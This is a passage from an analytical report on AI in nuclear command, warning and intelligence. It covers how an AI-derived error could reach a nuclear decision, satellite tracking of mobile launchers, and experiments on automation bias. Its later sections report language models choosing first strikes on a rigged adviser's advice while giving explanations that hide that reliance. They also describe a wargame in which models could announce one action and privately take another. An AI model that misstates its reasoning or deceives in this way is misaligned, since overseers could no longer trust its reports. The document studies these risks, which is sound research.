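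This reverses an older practice. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can JADC2 Help the Air Force Build a New Nuclear Command*, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, recalls that NC3 was completely separate from conventional command systems when he was a lieutenant. He expects the new NC3 to benefit from work on the joint network. In an October 2024 speech that Saalman quotes, Cotton argued that American superiority in AI allows "a more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", which he thought would strengthen deterrence.

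There are good reasons for conventional and nuclear forces to share networks. A war between nuclear powers would probably start with conventional weapons, and a president would need to know how that fighting was going before deciding anything about nuclear ones. With separate networks, the military can miss a contradiction that it would see on a shared one, and it has to buy the same thing twice.

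Progress has been slow. GAO's April 2025 audit, *Defense Command and Control*, found that officials did not know of anyone working on several of the network's critical problems, and the network's leaders told auditors that they lacked the authority to solve them. It also found that the Pentagon has been trying to define the effort since 2019 but still has no framework to guide spending or measure progress. Hays describes CJADC2 as focused on conventional operations, though its tools for detecting threats and sharing information are directly relevant to NC3. The link between the two is therefore partly an official goal and partly a prediction about where the tools will be used.

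According to GAO, CJADC2 is meant to replace a "swivel chair" model with an integrated one. In a swivel-chair command post, people turn from one screen to another and combine the data themselves. The work is slow and tiring, and they miss things. But they can see each source separately, just as the duty officers could when they rejected the false attack warning of June 1980. An integrated display could preserve that separation if its designers kept the individual sensor readings on the screen or at most one click away. It could also resolve disagreements between sensors automatically and show officers only the result.

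### How an ISR report could reach a nuclear assessment

The following path is hypothetical. It begins with a conventional command that is looking for a rival's mobile missile launchers during a crisis.

1. A satellite photographs vehicles leaving a missile base. Image-recognition software labels them as launchers for a missile that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, although they are fuel trucks.
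2. The command's network puts the label on a shared map and directs another satellite to look again. Cloud covers the area, so the second satellite sees nothing either way, and the label stays on the map.
3. A staff officer asks a language model to summarise the night's activity. The summary reads "launchers have dispersed" and leaves out the software's confidence score.
4. STRATCOM staff see the map and the summary. Following foreign nuclear forces is part of their job, so they raise their estimate of the rival's readiness.
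5. Two days later an infrared satellite reports a possible launch. The officers who assess the alarm consider the wider situation, which now includes the dispersed launchers.

Some public evidence supports each step. Maven labels objects in images. Software in the Global Information Dominance Experiments used one sensor's alert to direct another. The analyst in the ship episode turned a chatbot's answer into a standard report, and NC3 routinely takes in classified intelligence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) covers real-time data integration and distribution over NC3 networks, as well as ways for operators to override the system and reassess data. No public source shows an AI-generated label passing through every step to an attack assessment.

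An officer could read the summary aloud over the phone without a shared network, but the person at the other end could then ask where the information came from. On a shared map, the label appears without anyone having to vouch for it, and staff at several headquarters can treat it as settled before they have spoken to one another.

The two-source rule would stop the STRATCOM commander from offering strike options after the single satellite alarm, but it would not remove the launchers from the map. Someone would have to correct the label in step 2 or 3, before it entered the general picture.

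### Entanglement in both directions

Software faults can also move from conventional commands towards nuclear decisions, like the error in that example. If both kinds of headquarters run the same fusion software, an update that a conventional command needs urgently could introduce an error into nuclear warning. The workshop participants also worried that, as nuclear and conventional systems became more closely connected, staff would use AI models for purposes they were not built for.

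Entanglement also means that an attack with a conventional purpose can damage something nuclear forces need, such as communications satellites. The present Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites are nuclear-certified and would carry a launch order, but Hays points out that conventional forces have been their main users. An enemy who jammed them to disrupt a conventional battle would also interfere with the president's means of commanding nuclear forces.

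Warning satellites have the same double role. They detected Iraqi Scuds in 1991 and the Iranian missiles fired in January 2020 at American troops at the Al-Asad air base in Iraq. The 2020 detection helped the troops take shelter in time. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told senators in March 2026 that space systems had been critical to recent operations, including Midnight Hammer, the June 2025 bombing of Iranian nuclear sites. In the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Leaders say nuclear forces, space domain paramount to national security*, he adds that losing these systems would immediately harm the force's ability to fight. He meant space systems in general, but an enemy could draw the same conclusion about warning satellites. A country planning to fire conventional missiles at American bases would have a sound military reason to blind the satellites that would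 detect them.

If American missile warning satellites stopped working during a conventional war, American officers would have to decide why. An enemy might disable the satellites as part of a conventional battle in space, but doing so would also be a sensible first move in a nuclear attack, and American officials might see it as preparation for a first strike. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning and attack assessment systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

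In May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radar sites. The first attack damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia. A few days later, a drone flew more than 1,500 kilometres to attack another near Orsk. The Washington Post reported that American officials were worried because the sites had not supported Russia's war in Ukraine and damage to them could make Russia think its nuclear deterrent was at risk. A Ukrainian official told the newspaper that Russia did use the radars to watch Ukrainian drones and missiles. If so, the radars were ordinary military targets, but Russia's nuclear doctrine at the time allowed a nuclear response to attacks on critical military sites if the damage would undermine its nuclear forces' ability to respond.

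Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukrainian drones hit its warning radars, so such damage does not lead directly to nuclear war. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons that could have followed the drones. If American drones had hit the same radars during a war with NATO, Russian commanders would have had much more reason to fear that a nuclear attack would follow. They would also have had less evidence to judge by, because a damaged radar cannot confirm or contradict a satellite alarm from the direction it covered.

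AI could help officers tell an accident from an attack, for example by recognising that a satellite had failed in the same way as an older model. But a program that learns to treat the loss of sensors as a sign of nuclear attack may raise the alarm when a conventional attack destroys them. Whether the alarm is right depends on what the enemy intends, which cannot be determined from the loss of sensors alone.

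The military is partly separating nuclear from tactical satellite communications. The new strategic communications satellites will serve nuclear forces, while a separate family of protected satellites will serve tactical users. Warning data, by contrast, are being shared with more users and for more uses.

### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered the Golden Dome missile defence programme in January 2025 to protect the United States against missiles of every kind. The order called for interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile soon after launch. It also called for faster deployment of a satellite sensor that tracks hypersonic and ballistic missiles, and for a "custody layer" of satellites meant to keep watch on mobile targets on the ground before they fire.

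Hays counts that tracking sensor among the Pentagon's improvements to missile warning. The same detections would therefore help warn leaders that an attack had begun and guide the interceptors. The custody satellites would do ISR work, since following a launcher before it fires is part of strategic warning. Golden Dome would combine these functions in one system built for speed. An ICBM's engines burn for about three to five minutes, so an interceptor that has to reach the missile in that time must launch almost immediately. People could set the rules in advance, but they would have little time to discuss a particular launch.

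Missile defence and nuclear command need different standards of evidence. Defence software can reasonably be set to fire on fairly weak evidence, because firing at a false track wastes an interceptor, while waiting for certainty could mean losing a city. A president considering a nuclear response needs strong evidence. If the defence software labels a track "hostile" because it has passed the low threshold for interception, and that label appears on a display at NORAD or STRATCOM, officers could easily read more certainty into it than the sensors justify. A display showing interceptors already in flight would look even more convincing. It is not publicly known how Golden Dome's tracks would appear to the people who assess an attack.

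Better tracking could also make the conference calmer. If officers knew within two minutes that there was one missile and that it was heading for the open ocean, nobody would need to discuss strike options. A defence that could probably stop a handful of missiles would give a president more reason to wait during a small attack. Against hundreds of missiles, it would help much less, and the pressure to launch before impact would remain.

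Golden Dome also gives an enemy another reason to attack satellites. A country that wanted its missiles to get through would first try to blind the sensors that guide the interceptors, and that would also blind part of the American nuclear warning system.

### Shanahan's argument about false confidence

Shanahan worries more about leaders having too much confidence in what they are told than about software that launches missiles, a risk he considers well understood and fairly easy to prohibit. Small errors can pass through a chain of AI systems when each uses the previous one's output without checking it. Several programs may have processed the information before it reaches a leader, and stress makes automation bias worse. Systems outside NC3, such as intelligence tools and conventional command software, can contribute to this overconfidence without anyone in the nuclear chain knowing that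 AI was involved. He considers language models a more immediate danger than their distance from nuclear weapons suggests.

He published this in September 2025 and cited no case of it happening. The ship episode the following spring closely matched his description, except that it ended with a boarding party instead of a nuclear assessment. The episode supports his claim that an AI-derived error can pass through several readers who do not know its origin, but not his more speculative worry that many interacting AI models will behave in ways nobody designed.

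Hays rates software that prioritises information for commanders as a medium risk, below AI that assesses threats itself. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop considered early warning a low-stakes use when the software is rule-based. Both judgements look somewhat optimistic. In June 1980, false missile counts from a device far simpler than any AI led bomber crews to start their engines. Software that only selects and summarises information can also do damage weeks before an alarm, when nobody thinks of it as part of a nuclear decision.

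### The military case for AI

Officers who want AI in warning point to faster threats. In 2021 China tested a hypersonic glide vehicle that travelled partway around the Earth, and by then the United States had closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. Hypersonic glide vehicles can leave a president less time to respond than an ICBM on a predictable path. They also manoeuvre, so officers must track them continuously to know where they are going.

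The volume of data is growing as well. Whiting counts more than 1,300 active Chinese satellites, over 510 of them for ISR, and the American constellations are also growing. No staff could examine every image and signal by hand. Without software to select what people look at, most of the data would go unused, including images that could correct an analyst's false belief.

The equipment's age is also a problem, because old equipment breaks down and spare parts become hard to find. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, Davis (2026), who leads Air Force Global Strike Command, told senators how old its bombers and missiles are. The president's airborne command post is still a version of the Boeing 747-200, an airliner from the 1970s.

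The data argument is the most convincing of the three. Age is a reason to replace equipment, but the replacement could be a new radio or computer without machine learning. Speed is a better reason to automate detection and tracking than to automate the interpretation of a rival's behaviour, which usually develops over days. The workshop participants added that other measures, such as changes in nuclear doctrine, could also give a president more time, and that nobody had compared these with AI. They also feared that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions, which would use up the time saved.

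Shanahan agrees with the military that AI could improve early warning and give leaders a better picture of events, and he does not want to stop the military from adopting it. But he disputes the assumption that a picture that is better on average will be good enough in the worst case. He argues that no simulation can reproduce all of NC3 during a real crisis, and that a crisis would leave little time to ask how AI had shaped the intelligence. He therefore wants the military and intelligence agencies to start tracing now where AI affects the information that reaches nuclear decision-makers, including information from systems that nobody classifies as nuclear.

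## China, the United States and AI tracking of nuclear forces

American AI could affect a nuclear decision in Beijing even if the United States kept every AI-derived report out of its own NC3. China's leaders count on some of their missiles surviving an attack, because an enemy has little reason to strike first at a country that can always hit back. For missiles on lorries and submarines, this second-strike capability depends mostly on the enemy not knowing where they are. Software that found these missiles in satellite data would weaken that capability, even if it had no connection to any command system.

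Leaders who only suspect that a rival can find their nuclear forces can still respond by sending launchers out of their garrisons early, putting warheads on missiles, building more of both, or planning to fire on warning. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, wrote that threats to China's ability to retaliate might push it towards a larger force or launch on warning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) extends the argument to every nuclear power, saying that all of them have to assume a greater risk of losing their weapons as AI makes missiles and submarines easier to locate. This describes China's position fairly well but overstates the risk to a country with quiet submarines in a deep ocean.

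A rival can cause this fear without tracking launchers continuously. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that if a country could see its enemy preparing to move forces out of their bases, it might think it had a last chance to destroy them there. The launchers would then be safest after dispersing, but preparing to disperse would be the most dangerous stage.

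### From a photograph to a track

Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, conditions that occur over land about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a camera could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time. They conclude that even continuous photography from orbit should not seriously threaten a nuclear force.

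Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that a satellite collects as it moves, producing images as sharp as those from a much larger antenna. Radar can also detect moving vehicles, because their motion slightly changes the frequency of the echo. This is hard from orbit because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency far more. Other satellites detect radio signals, and a transmitter can be located by comparing the signals that several of them receive.

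Detection software then searches the data for possible launchers, and fusion software determines whether a radar echo, a photograph and a radio signal came from the same vehicle. Tracking software must keep track of that vehicle between observations. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 5 kilometres of its last known position after seven minutes without an observation. After an hour it could be anywhere within 40 kilometres, an area of some 5,000 square kilometres if the roads allow. If the software then picks up the wrong lorry, it will report that lorry as the launcher and give no sign of the error.

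Machine learning can help analysts handle the amount of data and can use a unit's habits to narrow the search. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, which describes how software can learn "patterns of life", the daily routines of people and organisations. A smartphone can exchange up to 200 fields of data with a mobile phone mast, and data brokers sell some of this information. An analyst might therefore notice, without seeing a missile, that a missile base had called in its staff.

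Cost used to rule out continuous radar coverage. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for finding mobile launchers. The system would have cost $33–46 billion to develop and build, and it could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20–40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each.

Since then the Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 small radar satellites that cost $5–10 million each and can show details 25 centimetres across. But each covers roughly a hundredth as much ground per orbit as one of the large radars in the 2007 study. Judged by coverage alone, matching 88 large satellites would take 8,800 small ones and cost $44–88 billion, which might be no cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran still expect that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface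 persistently. Hundreds is the more plausible number for a country that watches only the roads around known missile bases.

### How many launchers would escape

To disarm a rival, an attacker has to do several difficult things at once. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists them: stop the victim from launching on warning, find and destroy every missile submarine within minutes, and do the same to the mobile launchers. Suppose a country has 50 launchers on the road and the attacker has a 90% chance of knowing where each one is, independently of the others. The chance of knowing where all 50 are is

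$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

or about one in 200, and on average five launchers would escape. Even with a 99% chance for each launcher, the attacker would miss at least one about 40% of the time. The owner of the launchers would find this less comforting, because it would expect to lose 45 of them and could not be sure that the last five would get past missile defences. It also wouldn't know whether the attacker's true figure was 90% or 30%.

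*Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, applies a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to an American nuclear strike on China's ICBMs. In the model, none of the missiles in silos would survive a strike today, and at most two or three would in 2035. Mobile launchers would also fare badly if the strike caught them in their peacetime garrisons. If China had put them on high alert, at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads would survive a strike in the 2030s. Thirty warheads could devastate American cities, but advocates of missile defence want future systems to be able to stop an attack of that size.

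The figures for mobile launchers depend on detection rates from Wu's 2020 study, not from any test against Chinese forces. CSIS also doubts that the United States could carry out such a strike. The United States would have to hold back about half its deployed warheads to deter Russia, its conventional cruise missiles could not reach the silo fields deep inside China, and its aircraft could not wait overhead for a launcher to appear unless it controlled the airspace.

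Recent wars give mixed evidence on how well a military can find and destroy mobile missile launchers. American pilots had great difficulty finding Iraqi Scud launchers in 1991. In June 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian launchers, and Iran's attacks fell from 150 missiles in the first two waves to tens in later ones. But Israel had prepared for years and smuggled drones into Iran, and by its own count it still destroyed only a third of the launchers, which would be a disastrous result for a country trying to disarm a nuclear power.

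Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, published in a personal newsletter, pimpale infers that satellite tracking becomes critical only after the country that owns the launchers has raised its alert level. An attacker would then be relying on software that had rarely been used to track launchers outside their garrisons. Fetter and Sankaran add that a country may never use all its countermeasures in peacetime exercises, so nobody could be confident that the software would work against them in a war.

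### Decoys, disguise and jamming

In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile ICBM carried in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. The country had hundreds of thousands of these lorries. Suppose 100 such launchers are driving among 300,000 lorries, and a program recognises 90% of the launchers but wrongly flags one lorry in a thousand. It would flag about 390 vehicles, of which 90 would be launchers. If the disguise were perfect from above, the program would do no better than guessing.

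A country can also deploy fake transmitters. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly cheap to set up hundreds for every real one, and that generative AI could produce radio traffic that listeners would struggle to tell from real traffic. Launch units can avoid radio interception by using landlines. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), China is probably developing jammers specifically for use against SAR satellites.

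### Submarines

Claims that radar satellites will find submarines by their wakes look weak. A shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if it focused on one small patch of sea. But its operators would already need to know where the submarine was. A submarine travelling at five knots at a depth of 100 metres would leave no detectable waves, so even better software could not find it by its wake.

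Noise is an older problem for China's submarines. CSIS describes its six Type 094 missile submarines as roughly 100 times noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis, American and allied forces would probably confine them to protected waters near China, from which even the new JL-3 missile cannot reach most of the United States. On 6 July 2026 China fired a missile from a submarine more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, believe it was the older JL-2, which could hit Alaska or Hawaii from Chinese waters but not the continental United States. China therefore depends heavily on its mobile land-based launchers, which are much more vulnerable to radar satellites than submarines are.

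### Chinese companies and American forces

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, Chinese companies advertised that they could track the American military. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* describes MizarVision, which uses AI to analyse Chinese and Western satellite images together with ship and aircraft tracking data. Images attributed to the company showed two carrier groups heading to the Middle East, and the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. MizarVision isn't part of the Chinese military but holds the certificate required to supply it. Another firm, Jing'an Technology, said it had located more than 100 American warships.

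Carriers and air bases are much easier to find than nuclear forces in hiding. A carrier is over 300 metres long, a base stays in one place, and many ships and aircraft broadcast their positions for safety. A missile submarine on patrol is smaller, keeps moving and does not broadcast its position. Jing'an also posted what it called a recording of a conversation between two B-2 bombers, then later deleted it. American officials doubted that the firms could break into stealth aircraft's communications. The B-2 can carry nuclear weapons, but even a genuine recording would only show that someone had overheard bombers on a conventional mission.

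The companies also have a reason to exaggerate. MizarVision says it tracked the American build-up "months in advance" of the capture of Venezuela's president, but analysts told the newspaper that the operation took Beijing by surprise. The company's claim that it follows the transport of American medium-range missiles in Asia "in real time" would matter more if it were true. Those missiles are conventional, but hiding them involves the same problem as hiding nuclear ones. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) writes that the survival of new US Army and Marine Corps launchers against Chinese surveillance is in question.

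### China's early warning network

Launch on warning would let China use its silo missiles before an attack destroyed them. The U.S. Department of Defense assesses that in 2024 China probably made progress towards an "early warning counterstrike", which is similar to launch on warning. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. This is about as fast as the American system on Blair's timeline. China added two such satellites in 2024 and early 2025, and has several large radars that can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away.

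In December 2024 China fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to do in a counterstrike. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of the roughly 320 silos in its three new fields. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to support this number, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence. There is good evidence that China is building the means to launch on warning, but it is much less clear whether its leaders have decided to rely on launching that way, since extra silos also force an attacker to use more warheads.

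Analysts disagree about whether China would require two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before it launched a counterstrike, a safeguard called dual phenomenology. Korda thinks China's satellites and radars would work much like the American and Russian systems, which use this safeguard. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably has no such safeguard. They cite studies by Chinese military researchers who want to combine data from many sensors into a single assessment, often with machine learning. An officer who received only that assessment might not be able to tell whether a satellite, a radar or both had detected the missile.

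Richter and Tom also cite a review of 904 Chinese technical papers on AI. The Chinese researchers worried mainly about missing an attack, whereas American analysts worried more about false alarms. The Chinese priority is understandable for a country with a small nuclear force, which one missed attack could destroy. Several researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have nonetheless studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, though they look for technical fixes rather than rules that would slow a launch.

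Korda infers a procedure from the equipment, and Richter and Tom infer one from journal articles. China publishes so little about its NC3 that the lack of public discussion is weak evidence either way. Richter and Tom say they cannot be confident, and that separate assessments for each type of sensor would suggest a safeguard. The research they describe is still a reason for concern, because combining sensor data into a single verdict can hide a common-mode failure even if the written rules require two sensors.

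Saalman cites a study of another possible weakness. The Central Military Commission, China's top military body, would probably send a nuclear launch order directly to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands. But joint theatre command posts would collect and analyse the warning data. If so, China keeps its nuclear orders more separate from conventional command than it keeps the warning data that would inform them.

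### No first use

China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the promise in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the white paper states that China keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and will never join a nuclear arms race. The white paper also describes China building up its strategic early warning and rapid response.

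Launch on warning is compatible with China's no-first-use pledge if the warning is correct, since China would be responding to an attack already under way. If the warning is false, China would be using nuclear weapons first. Cunningham and Fravel go further and class launch on warning as a first-use posture. The pledge cannot prevent false warnings, so a government that intends to keep it has more reason than most to require strong evidence of an attack before launching.

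China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has an estimated 620 now. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, argues that China has expanded its arsenal mainly because it fears for the survival of its missiles, and that future growth will depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons Washington builds. Some American officials think China wants parity, or a force that can coerce its neighbours. The CSIS estimates support Zhang's explanation, because a country that might have fewer than 30 working warheads left after an attack has reason to worry about their survival. The estimates don't show how China would use a larger and safer force.

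### Chinese arguments about better reconnaissance

Some Chinese experts think AI could make nuclear rivals safer. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy, which argues that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when countries distrust each other and cannot guess each other's intentions. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University added that AI could reduce misjudgement by making early warning more reliable, and could help inspectors check arms control agreements. Fetter and Sankaran similarly argue that countries that can watch each other's forces by satellite have less need to assume the worst.

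The Tsinghua report also makes the opposite argument, that AI could weaken deterrence without finding every missile, by raising doubt about whether enough would survive. According to the report, American work on tracking mobile launchers already worries China and Russia. It suggests that a defender could deceive the enemy's software or attack its detection equipment, but warns that such moves could cause accidental escalation.

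Both arguments can apply to the same photograph of launchers parked in their garrison, because American analysts can learn from it both that China isn't preparing to fire and where the launchers are. Whether better reconnaissance calms a crisis therefore depends partly on whether the observed country thinks the observer could destroy what it sees. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom read this as indirect criticism of China's own posture.

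### How each side can misread the other

The United States has a non-nuclear reason to look for Chinese missile launchers. China's DF-26 missile can threaten American bases with conventional warheads, and the Pentagon also considers it well suited to carrying a low-yield nuclear warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would search for DF-26 launchers to protect their bases. Chinese officers would see satellites and aircraft searching for missiles that might be nuclear, and could not know whether the search would extend to the rest of China's nuclear forces.

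| Action | A defensive reason for it | How the rival could read it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States watches Chinese missile roads with radar satellites | To find conventional missiles aimed at its bases | Preparation to destroy China's nuclear forces |
| China jams the satellites | To keep its launchers hidden | An attempt to blind the United States before attacking |
| China moves launchers out of garrison | To protect them from a first strike | Preparation to fire |
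| China loads silos and adds warning satellites | To be sure it can retaliate | A force for coercion or a first strike |

If American analysts saw jamming and dispersal on the same night, they might treat them as two independent signs of an attack, although both could be responses to American surveillance.

Separation inside the United States would not reassure China either. American ISR would still locate Chinese launchers even if it had no control link to any weapon, ran on networks with no connection to NC3 and labeled every AI-derived finding. The 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons would not help much. Shaw and colleagues say a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" because AI can corrupt the information that person relies on. But even with accurate information, a Chinese leader who correctly believed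 that American software had found most of China's launchers could decide to fire on the next warning instead of waiting for confirmation.

China cannot check whether images from an American satellite go to planners of conventional or nuclear strikes, and the United States has the same difficulty with China's ISR satellites. Advance notice of missile tests would at least remove one source of confusion. China notified the United States before it fired an ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024, but Korda quotes the Pentagon's assessment that China has shown "no appetite" for talks on a regular notification arrangement between the two countries.

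## Experiments on how people and language models handle warnings and crises

An error in AI-processed warning or ISR can affect a nuclear decision only if someone accepts it. Much therefore depends on whether the officer or analyst catches the error or passes it on with more authority than it deserves. Several experiments test how people treat a machine's advice about a threat, though none used serving missile-warning officers. In other experiments, language models play the leaders in a nuclear crisis. These give some idea of how a model might advise a government, but not of how well software interprets radar data.

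### An AI adviser for spotting enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI program or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training. They randomly chose whether the adviser's suggestion was right.

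People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they found no general preference for AI over human advisers. People changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI when both were well tested, and more often for the AI when both were half-trained.

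These rates measure influence rather than error, because changing a wrong answer on good advice is sensible. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so the study is weak evidence about people who are good at their job.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They analysed the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, and the survey group 18.2%.

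The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in training (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person hardly mattered to them. The young public reacted almost equally to all four advisers. For a provenance rule, these results suggest that labeling a report "AI-derived" might change little by itself, and that trained readers would make better use of a note on how the software had performed in tests.

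Distrust can be dangerous too. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, in their account, rejected the ship's computer's correct identification of the plane as civilian. In about 45% of the rounds they analysed, for cadets and public alike, the AI was right and the person did not switch to its answer. They classify this as "algorithm aversion", the rejection of good advice from a machine. The 45% figure probably overstates the distrust. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis appears to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. The same problem probably makes the figures for over-trust too low, because people who had already made the AI's mistake could not switch to it.

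Why the cadets did better is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that their military and AI training helped, but do not claim to have shown this. The cadets were also better at the task itself, getting 77% correct in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the young public. The statistical analysis adjusts for this, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public also answered in 2022, before three years of news about chatbots' mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that the pictures had not changed and that most people still know little about AI.

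Like the cadets, a missile-warning crew must decide quickly whether a machine's label fits the data. But a crew has procedures, several sensors and other command centres to phone, while each cadet worked alone from still pictures. The experimental adviser was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any software a military would keep. That high error rate probably makes the results too reassuring. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more over-trust errors with software that is constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. The experiment also could not test omissions, such as an operator overlooking a real attack because the software raised no alarm.

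### A false warning of a nuclear attack

The experiment closest to Petrov's situation in 1983 comes from Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*. Tao presented 113 people with five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications. Participants had a minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

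In the fifth crisis the indicators suggested little danger, but Tao rigged the output shown to participants who had an AI adviser so that it put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike. Some of these participants had seen the adviser do well in all four earlier crises, and others had seen it fail badly in one. The head counts in the table are inferred from Tao's percentages and the total of 113.

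| Group | Chose to strike first | People |
|---|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI adviser with a good record | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI adviser that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

With so few people, the true rate for a trusted adviser could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 48%, but the increase is still large. The adviser's assessment supposedly came from the same 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves, so those who followed it were counting one source twice.

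Tao acknowledges several limits. No group had a human adviser, so participants might have deferred just as much to a trusted analyst, in which case the effect has little to do with automation. Two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and only 9% had military ties. They also played a president making a decision, whereas a warning officer assesses an alarm and reports it. Tao thinks the effect could be weaker in a real crisis, since people who might start a nuclear war would presumably think harder. But it could also be stronger under stress, with thousands of indicators that nobody has time to read, or after years of good experience with the software rather than four short exercises.

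Seeing one bad failure brought the strike rate back to the level of people with no AI adviser. This is encouraging for training, because a military could easily show its officers such failures in exercises. But Tao's participants had seen the failure only minutes earlier, and it is unknown whether the caution would last through months of quiet shifts.

Tao also ran the crises on two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times per condition. Without an adviser, neither model chose a strike in the fifth crisis. With the trusted adviser, GPT-3.5 chose to strike in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine strikes, its explanation cited the indicators and did not mention the adviser. Newer models might do better, but the result suggests that a model used to check another's alarm could repeat the first model's mistake and give a reason that makes it look like a separate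 finding.

### How people see automated nuclear threats

People also form views about an enemy's use of automation. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. Respondents read either a vague threat, an explicit nuclear threat under human control, or an explicit nuclear threat that a computer would carry out automatically.

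All three samples gave at least some evidence that automation made a nuclear threat more credible or made people more willing to give in, though the researchers call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". In the opening summary of their later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), they omit this caveat and say that automated threats were more credible. Members of the public also thought an automated threat was more likely to end in accidental nuclear use, but the MPs did not. Any sample of MPs is bound to be small, so the study could have missed a modest effect among them.

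The experiment concerned automated launch, which "no control link" would rule out. Its participants did not have to interpret a warning, so it is only indirectly relevant to early warning. Leaders who believe a rival has automated its forces may take an ambiguous alarm more seriously. Politicians who do not connect automation with accidents may not think to ask what software contributed to an assessment.

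### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time, and their choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

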